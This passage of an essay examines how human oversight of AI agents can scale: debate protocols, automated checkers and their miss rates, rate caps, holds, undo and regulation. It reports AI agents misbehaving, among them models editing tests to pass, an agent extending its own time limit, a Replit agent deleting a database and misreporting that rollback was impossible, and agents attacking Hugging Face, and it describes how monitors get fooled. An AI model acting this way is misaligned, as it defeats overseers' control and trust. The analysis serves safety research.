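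The system could also refer to a person any case unlike those it was trained on, whatever its score. This should help with strange-looking actions. But a polite three-sentence message in a web form looks like millions of harmless ones, so it would probably still have reached the police.

### When misses come to light on their own

As long as a scoring program does better than chance, reviewers find more harm with the same 200 reviews, so triage does raise the throughput limit. Whether the company can tell how much harm is left depends on how mistakes come to light. If an agent pays refunds, customers who receive too little will complain, and the accounts will eventually show if it pays too much. Staff can then trace each mistake to the score it got, as Lång and colleagues did with cancers, and estimate the miss rate without a huge audit.

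Other harms leave no such trace. A client may never learn that an agent's legal advice was slightly wrong, and a weakness in a program can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. For these harms, the scoring program is almost the only source of information, even about the harms it misses. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, even though it was a break-in at another organisation.

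This makes a drop in detected harmful actions hard to interpret. Suppose the number that staff find falls from 8 a day to 4. The agents may have become safer, taking 5 harmful actions a day, of which one gets through. Or they may still take 10 a day, and the scoring program may have become worse and now misses 6. An auditor checking 100 unflagged actions a day would expect to take about 1,000 days to find a harmful one in the first case and about 170 in the second. In either case, the company would see the same drop and a clean audit for months.

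## Letting machines check the work while people judge small parts

Triage leaves most of the agents' work unread, and the overseer often can't tell how much harm remains in it. A bolder reply to the argument that human speed caps oversight is that nobody needs to read that work. If machines can reduce a long task to a few small questions that a person can settle in a minute each, the person can judge the whole task without seeing most of it.

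The best-developed version is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. An overseer who reads a summary, by contrast, depends on one machine's account.

### A disputed sum, settled with one look

Suppose an agent called Alice adds up 1,024 receipts and reports a total of $51,300. A second agent, Bob, says the total is $51,200. Their employer could add up all the receipts, but there is a quicker way:

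1. Alice and Bob each give a subtotal for the first 512 receipts and another for the last 512. Each agent's subtotals must add up to the total that agent gave.
2. Because the totals differ, the agents must disagree about at least one half. They keep that half and drop the other.
3. They split it into two groups of 256 and do the same again.
4. After ten halvings, a single receipt is left. Alice says it is for $137, and Bob says $37.
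5. The employer looks at the receipt. It is for $37, so Alice loses.

Once Alice has given a false total, she has to give a false subtotal at every stage, until she is wrong about a single receipt that anyone can check. A million receipts would take 20 halvings and a billion would take 30, but the employer would still look at only one.

The receipt proves that Alice's total is wrong, but not that Bob's is right. If both misread another receipt in the same way, they would never argue about it. Debate therefore depends on at least one side knowing the truth and wanting to win, which is a concern when both debaters are copies of one model.

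Arguments about other kinds of work can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The reviewing model flags one function as returning a wrong value, and the coding model defends it by tracing the function step by step. The reviewing model disputes a step that uses a software library, and the coding model cites the library's documentation. The reviewing model responds that the company runs a different version. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

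### How many human judgements a debate needs

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the task. In their simplest method, one AI debater writes out every step of its work, the other identifies one step as wrong, and a person judges only that step. An honest debater needs little more computing power than the task takes, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

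The proof rests on three main assumptions:

- A complete written argument exists that people could check if they had enough time.
- The debaters can predict accurately what a person would say about any step.
- Human mistakes are random. If most reviewers wrongly believe that some encryption method is safe, debate will reward the model that agrees with them.

A constant number of judgements can still be large. When people's judgements vary, the number needed grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer shifts when those judgements shift slightly. The published method samples a disputed step 192 × (150K)² × log 100 times, which is about 20 million human judgements when K is 1. The proof only has to show that some fixed number is enough, so a practical version might need far fewer. But the theorem is about growth, and doesn't show that the number is small enough to be practical.

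*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge must read. For a million-bit input, the judge must read about 20, mainly because it takes 20 bits to name one location among a million. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether a judge could read as little in debates between real language models.

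With debate, the human effort per task is nearly independent of the task's length, but the total still grows with the number of tasks. At Anthropic, reviewing 17,000 code changes a day would have needed about 354 people. If debaters disagreed about 5% of the changes and a person took five minutes to settle each dispute, nine people would be enough. Those nine would fall behind if the number of changes grew fortyfold.

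The 2023 proposal requires even less human work, because people judge debates only while developers are training the models. Once the system is in use, the models still debate, without human involvement. Users trust Alice's answer unless Bob finds a flaw.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the argument about the receipts because he knew the correct subtotals, but sometimes a debater knows that an argument is wrong and can't find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but not which, so he will probably challenge a range that contains no factor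 and lose.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It appeared in early debate experiments as well as in theory. The 2025 paper's answer is to change Bob's job:

1. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the false one.
3. Alice picks a claim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and says which.
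4. They repeat this with the claim she picked. In the last round, a person judges one small claim, and Alice gains only if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named.

In the primes example, Bob can say that one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each a 10% chance. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show that any of his estimates is unreasonable, and her claim fails.

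Each debate needs only one human judgement, however long the task is. But the method guarantees correct answers only on average, not for every question, and the computation Bob needs rises about eightfold with each extra claim Alice adds to a step. Honest arguments must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't overturn the conclusion. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

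In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) improved on this with a method that works for each individual question. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her statistical method, and cites 66 of them. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false example by checking one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance if he checks ten. If Alice had cited only 50 papers, one false example would defeat her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can win by showing that a single mistake would defeat her argument.

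The number of attempts Bob needs rises with each layer of argument. If his chance is one in four at each of five layers, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is one in 1,024, and he needs about 3,000 attempts to be 95% sure of finding one. This is far less work than checking all 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better unless it assumes something about how human judgement works. Bob can do much of the searching himself if he can predict what the judge would say.

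Many safety claims are fragile in this way. "None of the agent's 10,000 steps leaked a password" is false if a single step did. A debater that can search the record and recognise a leak can point to it, so debate works well for catching this kind of harm. It helps much less with harm that a model wouldn't recognise.

A debater can influence a judge's other beliefs even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can slant its reports slightly in every round to convey something unrelated to the question, and still win.

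### Proof checking and the local smoothing conjecture

In formalized mathematics, machines already do nearly all of the checking. A mathematician using a system such as Lean writes a theorem in an exact formal language, and a program checks every step of the proof against fixed rules of logic. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. People only need to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

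In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus and for how long. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a version in Lean the next day, according to Yang Liang (2026) of the Chinese news site DoNews. Human referees often take months over a major proof. Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, reports that AI's ability to translate proofs into formal language is changing mathematics.

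Reading the theorem statement is a small job, but the result depends on it. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula can look right and mean something else. Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

OpenAI had released 372 other mathematical results on 6 October, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. People still had to compare about 156 statements with the original problems, which is far less work than reading 156 proofs.

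The theorems about debate show why such checks are useful. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used Lean to verify a version of their 2023 result on variable human judgement. The main theorem of the 2025 paper defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026, about a year after the original.

A checked proof doesn't give anyone an understanding of the result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Deciding whether a theorem is true doesn't require waiting for those groups.

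### Why most questions have no exact statement

An overseer usually wants to know whether an agent did what its user wanted without causing harm, and nobody knows how to write that down exactly. Only parts of it can be made exact. For example, a programmer can state precisely, and sometimes prove, that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, but can't do the same for the requirement that it does what customers need.

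Much of what people want also seems too obvious to mention until an agent does the opposite. In an example from Li and colleagues, the user of an agent doing social science may not think to forbid it from calculating hundreds of statistics and reporting only the most surprising one. The instructions behind Claude's false police tip had a similar gap.

Replacing the real question with an exact one can make things worse. A machine can easily check whether all the tests pass, but Li and colleagues note that models in badly configured training have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass. Debate is meant for vaguer questions, since a human judges the outcome instead of a formal rule.

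### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people hard questions about a text and showed them arguments for two competing answers, followed by counterarguments. These people did no better than those who saw no arguments.

Longer debates worked better in a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues. People judged questions about stories they couldn't read, while the debaters, who were also people, could read and quote the stories. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consulting a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the sessions with one adviser, so judges had less to read.

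Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in a similar task. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

In both experiments, the judges were at a disadvantage mainly because they couldn't see the story. An accurate quotation can settle a question about a plot, and any of the judges could have answered the questions by reading the text. Overseers of advanced AI may have the whole record and still not understand it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones. Debate beat a single adviser, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was much less consistent when the debaters had no text to quote that was hidden from the judge.

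Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) gave human judges the harder task of assessing disputed claims about COVID-19, on which people already had strong opinions. Debate between two AI systems improved accuracy by 10% overall compared with a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15% for judges who started with mainstream views but only about 5% for sceptics.

A simpler arrangement is an AI critic, which lists possible faults for a person to consider. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to find bugs in code written by models. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. People working with the critic caught about as many as the critic alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so they contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms.

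Having a critic model point out possible bugs for a person to check is useful, because checking a specific complaint usually takes less time than searching for a bug. But it doesn't help with bugs the critic misses. Developers have also begun to leave the person out. Li and colleagues describe large-scale training in mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

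### How automated checkers perform on agents' actions

Claude Code's auto mode, the checker that caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 human testers, judges risky actions before they run. It therefore avoids the reaction-time limit as well as the throughput limit. Anthropic describes two stages in the original version:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
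| Quick first check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With a slower second look at whatever the first check blocks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look makes the checker tolerable to use but causes more misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. This precaution is sensible because other monitors at Anthropic had read Claude's reasoning and accepted its mistaken claim that it was in a simulation.

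In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the checker might treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Questions about what somebody meant can't be stated exactly.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database.

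These percentages apply only to sessions that the safety system flagged. Users also chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. And a model graded the harm, so it could have missed the same harms as the checker. The comparison makes it plausible that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, but a randomised trial would be much stronger evidence.

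Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the checker by adding artificial attacks to records of real coding work. After Apollo showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the checker, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. So the improvement did not come only from memorising examples. However, real attackers would keep changing their methods, and the test lasted only two weeks.

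A third test shows how easily people can credit a checker for the agent's own resistance to attacks. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with all permission checks off, so the models were already resisting nearly all of them.

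After auto mode has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually. OpenAI uses a model to monitor its own coding agents, but it reviews each session after it has ended, too late to stop an action, and passes suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

### Judgements that machines make badly

Machine checkers do much worse when a question has no agreed answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the label 60% of the time. The estimate for people was 77%.

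Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. So the models that can prove famous conjectures have not become noticeably better at this task.

Debate might help, but the debaters would need to find smaller claims that decide which proposal is better. Checking a version number can settle an argument about code, but a research proposal may be better because its question is more important, and debaters who split "importance" into ten parts could end up with ten disagreements that are just as hard to judge. People also agree with the experts' labels on only 77% of the pairs, so a debate that ended in one person's verdict could easily get the wrong answer.

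### Whether this is still human oversight

When machines do the checking, people still have two main jobs. One is to set the standard. Auto mode comes with more than 20 default rules about what to block. Users can change these rules and specify which websites and storage systems they trust. Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm.

People's other job is to judge the checker. Cat Wu describes how her team did this for code review in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). At first, people reviewed every change. Over more than six months, the team stopped requiring human review for files where the automated reviewer was catching every problem. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of tests that each new version of the automated reviewer must pass.

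This can reasonably be called human oversight, because people choose the rules, settle the disputes that machines can't, and can withdraw the checker if it performs badly. A judge who isn't an engineer can similarly decide why a bridge collapsed by listening to experts on both sides. People may also catch more harm this way than by reading everything themselves, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. If so, insisting that they read it all could mean choosing a worse result because the process looks more human.

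The opposite view is that people are still called overseers but no longer do the overseeing. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the human in a debate as a "passive judge" who decides between arguments. Such a judge sees only what the debaters raise, and so doesn't learn of a mistake they both miss. Under the 2023 proposal, no person judges anything once the system is in use. The overseer may still have the power to switch the system off but, like Wiener's patient with ataxia, may not get the information needed to use that power.

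The answer depends largely on whether people can find out that the checker is failing without relying on it. They can with wrong refunds, which come to light on their own, but they may not be able to with bad legal advice. If they can't, their authority over the system is mostly formal. Wu's team is somewhere in between because it learns from incidents. A security flaw that nobody has noticed causes no incident, so it never enters the tests that the next reviewer has to pass.

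## Slowing the machine or setting its limits in advance

An overseer who can't read or react any faster may still cope if they have more time, or if the AI agent's mistakes do less damage. An operator can cap how fast the agent acts, delay its riskiest actions, or block some actions entirely. Most of these measures don't depend on a machine's judgement, so they still work when an automated checker misses something.

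### Caps, holds, permissions and undo

| Remedy | Limit it relieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate cap (a maximum number of actions an hour) | Both | The agent finishes later |
| Hold (a waiting period before an irreversible action) | Reaction time | Urgent actions wait too |
| Spending or permission limit | Both, for whatever it rules out | The agent can't do some legitimate work |
| Staged release (a few users get a change first) | Reaction time | Most users wait for improvements |
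| Undo | Reaction time | Storage, and any good work done since the mistake |
| Automatic stop | Reaction time | False alarms interrupt good work |

With a rate cap, the damage depends on how long the overseer takes to respond:

worst-case damage = actions per hour × hours to respond × damage per action

If an agent wrongly pays 50 refunds a minute at $50 each, and its overseer takes four hours to notice and stop it, the company loses $600,000. With a cap of ten refunds an hour, it loses $2,000. A spending limit of $1,000 a day is stricter, because it limits the day's loss to $1,000 even if the overseer is away all day. The cap has to cover all the agents together, though, since 50 agents each capped at ten refunds an hour can still issue 500 refunds an hour. Neither measure helps when a single action does all the damage.

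Rate caps also shorten the queue for review. For the reviewer who can check six items an hour, cutting arrivals from 5.4 to 4.5 an hour reduces the average wait from 90 minutes to 30, but the company gives up a sixth of the agents' output.

Permission limits can replace some difficult judgements. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The automated checker detected the mismatch, but using an account that couldn't grant that role would also have prevented the error. In another case, Claude tried to shut down programs in about two thousand places on a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. A rule against stopping more than 20 programs at once would have blocked the shutdown, but it would also block an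 engineer's legitimate clean-up.

An agent must not be able to change its own limits. A limit stored in a file that the agent can edit does not reliably constrain it. In 2024 Sakana AI tested a system called The AI Scientist, which ran its own experiments under a time limit. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

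Staged release limits how many users a fault affects before people find it. If a company with a million users gives new code to 1% of them, and the code fails for one user in a thousand, about ten people have trouble instead of a thousand. But rare faults may not appear in the first stage. If none of the first 10,000 users has trouble, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, so up to about 300 people could still have trouble after full release.

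Undoing an agent's actions can help an overseer who had no time to react. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who had told it to change nothing. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that undo requires an earlier state that is safe to return to, and some actions leave none. They also note that someone must specify the trigger for an automatic stop in advance, which is hard for an agent that works in unfamiliar situations.

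A company can apply all these limits to its own agents, but those agents increasingly deal with other organisations' agents. Reid and colleagues find that this gradually puts the controls out of the company's reach. A bank, for example, may have to cap incoming requests itself, because it can't rely on every customer to limit how many their agent sends.

### How much time an overseer needs

A hold or an undo is useful only if it leaves enough time for a human response. The condition is

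time until the harm is irreversible > time to detect + understand + decide + stop

Suppose an agent deletes a customer database at 10:40 a.m. The company makes a backup every hour, on the hour, and keeps the latest 24 copies.

- **Records entered since 10:00** exist nowhere else. Their loss is irreversible at once, so no overseer could be fast enough.
- **Older records** survive in the 10:00 copy. The system overwrites that copy at 10:00 the next morning, which leaves 23 hours and 20 minutes.

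If customers complain within 10 minutes, and engineers take 20 minutes to find the cause, 10 to decide what to do and an hour to restore the data, the response takes an hour and 40 minutes. The company easily meets the condition for the older records. But if the deletion happens at 6:40 on a Friday evening and nobody looks until 9:00 on Monday morning, more than 62 hours pass, and the backup system has by then replaced every good copy with a copy of the empty database.

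Faster people would not solve either problem. Backing up every five minutes would limit the immediate loss to at most five minutes of records, and keeping copies for a week would cover the weekend. Both require more storage. The copies must also be stored where the agent can't delete them, or the time available falls to zero.

Now take a payment of $40,000 that an agent sends to a fraudster's account at 3 p.m. on Monday, with a 24-hour hold:

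| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Detect: finance staff read the list of held payments at 9 a.m. on Tuesday | 18 hours |
| Understand: they phone the supplier to check the account number | 1 hour |
| Decide: a manager replies to their message | 2 hours |
| Stop: they cancel the payment | 5 minutes |

The total is 21 hours and 5 minutes, so they cancel the payment with nearly three hours to spare. Without the hold, an instant transfer would have gone through in seconds. Sending out the list at 5 p.m. on Monday would save 16 hours, while a quicker way to cancel would save almost no time. The same payment made on a Friday would go out on Saturday afternoon, before anyone had read the list, so the hold should count only working days.

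A hold doesn't increase how much people can review. If 6.6 payments arrive each working hour and staff can check six, the backlog reaches a full working day of checking after two weeks, and payments start to go out unread. The company could cancel unread payments instead of releasing them, but then it would pay some genuine bills late.

Some actions have to be stopped in advance because their harm can't be reliably undone. For example, once an agent has published confidential data, somebody may already have copied it. Anthropic therefore lists sending code or passwords to outsiders among the actions that Claude Code's checker should never approve. A user who wants to do this has to switch the checker off or run the command personally.

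### Steering, watching and auditing in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh treat setting limits before a run as part of "steering" an agent. They compare steering with monitoring the agent as it runs and auditing its work afterwards. They did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code could do ordinary research tasks acceptably.

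One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds, then averaged the results across the group. Instead, it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

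Auditing can find a fault that nobody expected, but it comes late and takes a long time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes half an hour to read at an ordinary pace.

Monitoring can be quicker if the overseer knows what to look for. In another task, the agent had to label when each of a fly's legs was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher could glance at a plot of the two front legs and see whether the analysis was roughly right. He also knew of an error that this glance would miss. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

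The team examined its agents' work after each run rather than watching them continuously. The leg plot is therefore a good example of a useful signal, but not evidence that people would spot a problem in time to intervene.

Steering an agent before it starts avoids the reaction-time limit. An instruction to average each fly separately would probably have prevented the shortcut and takes seconds to write, but a scientist has to think of it first. The team debated how much method to put in its instructions, since writing a very detailed prompt could mean doing the agent's reasoning for it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with sparse ones, but used more tokens.

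These practices work best together, since a shortcut found in one audit can inform the instructions for later runs. Passi and Singh argue that users can't do this alone, and that employers must give them time, training and the authority to halt an agent. Their evidence is a close study of a few cases, which shows how each practice fails but not how many faults it catches.

### Acting unless someone objects

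Under supervision by veto, a machine announces what it is about to do and does it unless a person objects within a set time. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank placed this arrangement on a ten-level scale of automation, one level above a machine that waits for approval. The difference matters most when the overseer is busy or confused, because a machine under veto goes ahead if the overseer doesn't respond, instead of waiting.

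A short veto window gives a busy reviewer almost no control. Suppose she can check six actions an hour, 5.4 arrive each hour, and each can be vetoed for only 30 seconds. About 90% will go ahead before she opens them. For the rest, she has at most 30 seconds to do a review that takes ten minutes.

Air defence is the classic case, because an incoming missile may leave operators only seconds to respond. The American Patriot system can fire automatically unless its operators intervene, or fire only on their command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

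The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry. As the Tornado descended, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply, probably because of a power failure its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen.

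The crew launched the missile themselves, so this wasn't supervision by veto, but it shows how little a person's decision may add when the machine provides most of the information. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

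A minute is ample for a simple reaction, but the crew had no good way to check the screen. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only the ones Iraq was known to have. Other people had made most of the decisions behind these problems long before that minute began. The American investigation found that the crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

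On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In this case the crew's role was closer to a veto. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode and fired when the crew readied the launchers against what looked like a ballistic missile. A report in the AI Incident Database describes operators seeing friendly aircraft labelled as incoming missiles. The system corrected some of these errors but not others, so an operator couldn't safely ignore the screen or rely on it.

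Even an officer with clear authority to cancel may not use it in time. In December 2024 an American warship shot down a friendly jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigation's finding that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. During that time, someone on the radio asked the ship to stop shooting.

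A veto is reasonable when the window is long enough for all four steps and a mistake would do little harm. For example, an agent could give a week's notice before closing unused accounts and keep the data for a month afterwards.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and override or disregard that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

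These duties had been due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise Article 14 for assuming that an overseer can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions. They also find that the supplier must build in oversight measures or describe them, but the organisation that uses the system isn't clearly required to carry them out. That organisation must still assign a competent person, monitor the system, and suspend it when certain risks arise. Many agents may fall outside the high-risk category.

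A stop button can also satisfy the wording of Article 14 even if overseers cannot press it in time. Regulators could require suppliers to state how soon each kind of action becomes irreversible and how long overseers took to respond in tests. This requirement could go in the technical standards for high-risk systems, which are still being prepared. Financial regulators already require brokers to set numerical limits that block orders automatically.

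Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms, compared them with research on how people perform, and found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a nominal overseer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails.

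Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and give evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. His evidence came largely from algorithms that advise officials, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, rather than from agents. But Anthropic's study, in which testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, suggests that his criticism applies to agents too. Agencies could gather the evidence he asks for by planting errors, as that study did.

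Some companies are writing rules for the models themselves. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The models must also treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if it helps them finish a task. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft runs to 37 pages and should guide development from 2027.

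Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the July attack on Hugging Face by roughly 700 OpenAI agents "a warning shot". If an agent can prevent its own shutdown, the rest of a response is useless. But even if a model always obeys a stop order, someone still has to know when to give one. Microsoft intends to train its models on the code, and training may not work perfectly, so limits outside the model would still be necessary.

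### The pressure against slowness

Safeguards that slow an agent down reduce the benefit of using it. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode, in which the agent rarely has to wait for a person, ship about 25% more code changes than others. This is only an association, and productive programmers may have been quicker to adopt auto mode. Still, an employer who believes that auto mode causes even half of the difference has a strong reason not to bring back approval prompts.

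Users also remove the delays themselves. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some commands run without asking. For most of them, the rule covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so it restricted very little. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Gusto, a payroll company and Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they had begun to bypass permission checks entirely.

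A safeguard's value depends on how many people leave it on. If a slow check stops 95% of harmful actions but half of users disable it, it stops 47.5% of them overall. If a quick check stops only 80% but 90% of users keep it on, it stops 72%. This is a good argument for pausing only the few actions that are hard to undo.

Waiting also wastes more potential output as agents get faster. At 103 tokens a second, an agent could write about 370,000 tokens in an hour of waiting, and at two and a half times that speed, over 900,000. A person still needs the same amount of time to phone a supplier, so operators are more tempted to shorten the hold with each new model. They can avoid much of this loss by giving the agent something else to do. An agent with one payment on hold can still prepare the next twenty, unless they depend on the first.

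Competition makes restraint harder when the reward goes to whoever finishes first. If one company spends a day checking each release and its rival doesn't, the rival hears from customers a day sooner every time. Neither may want to wait alone, even if both would prefer that everyone wait. A common rule solves this, as when an exchange pauses trading for all firms at once. Reuters reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their calls in September 2026 for the industry to pace AI's development, and that Suleyman wants the laboratories to coordinate, but these calls don't commit anyone to slowing down.

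### When slowness does the harm

In some tasks, waiting for a person is more dangerous than acting without one. One example is the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers in January 2003. David Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, or grew about 130-fold in a minute. Within ten minutes, Slammer had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet. A defender who needed five minutes to approve each response would have been far too late.

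The choice then depends on comparing two mistakes. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, a defence system should act without asking when

p × harm from waiting > (1 − p) × harm from acting wrongly

Suppose an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, and waiting 15 minutes for a person during a real attack would cost $100,000. The expected cost of waiting is $10,000. Disconnecting one laptop by mistake might cost $200 in lost work, which gives an expected cost of $180 because the alarm has a 90% chance of being false, so the system should disconnect it immediately. Shutting down a hospital's whole network by mistake might cost $500,000, which gives an expected cost of $450,000, so the system should ask a person first.

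Automatic defence is therefore safest when the response is easy to reverse. Locking an account for ten minutes, unlike deleting it, gives a person time to investigate. Automatic responses also need limits, because an attacker may trigger them on purpose, for instance by entering wrong passwords until the system locks out every employee.

The Patriot crew faced the hardest version of this problem. Waiting could have killed them if the symbol on their screen had been a real missile, and firing at a friendly aircraft was irreversible, so neither a hold nor an undo could help within that minute. The remedies had to come earlier, through narrower criteria, better communications and a warning in the Tornado's cockpit for every kind of transponder failure.

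Slowing machines down can be a defence. In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, noticed that ordinary computers rarely contact many unfamiliar machines quickly, while an infected computer tries to reach as many as it can. He proposed limiting each computer to about one new connection a second and putting the rest in a queue. Normal users would hardly notice the limit, but a virus would spread far more slowly, and the infected computer could be identified by its suddenly long queue.
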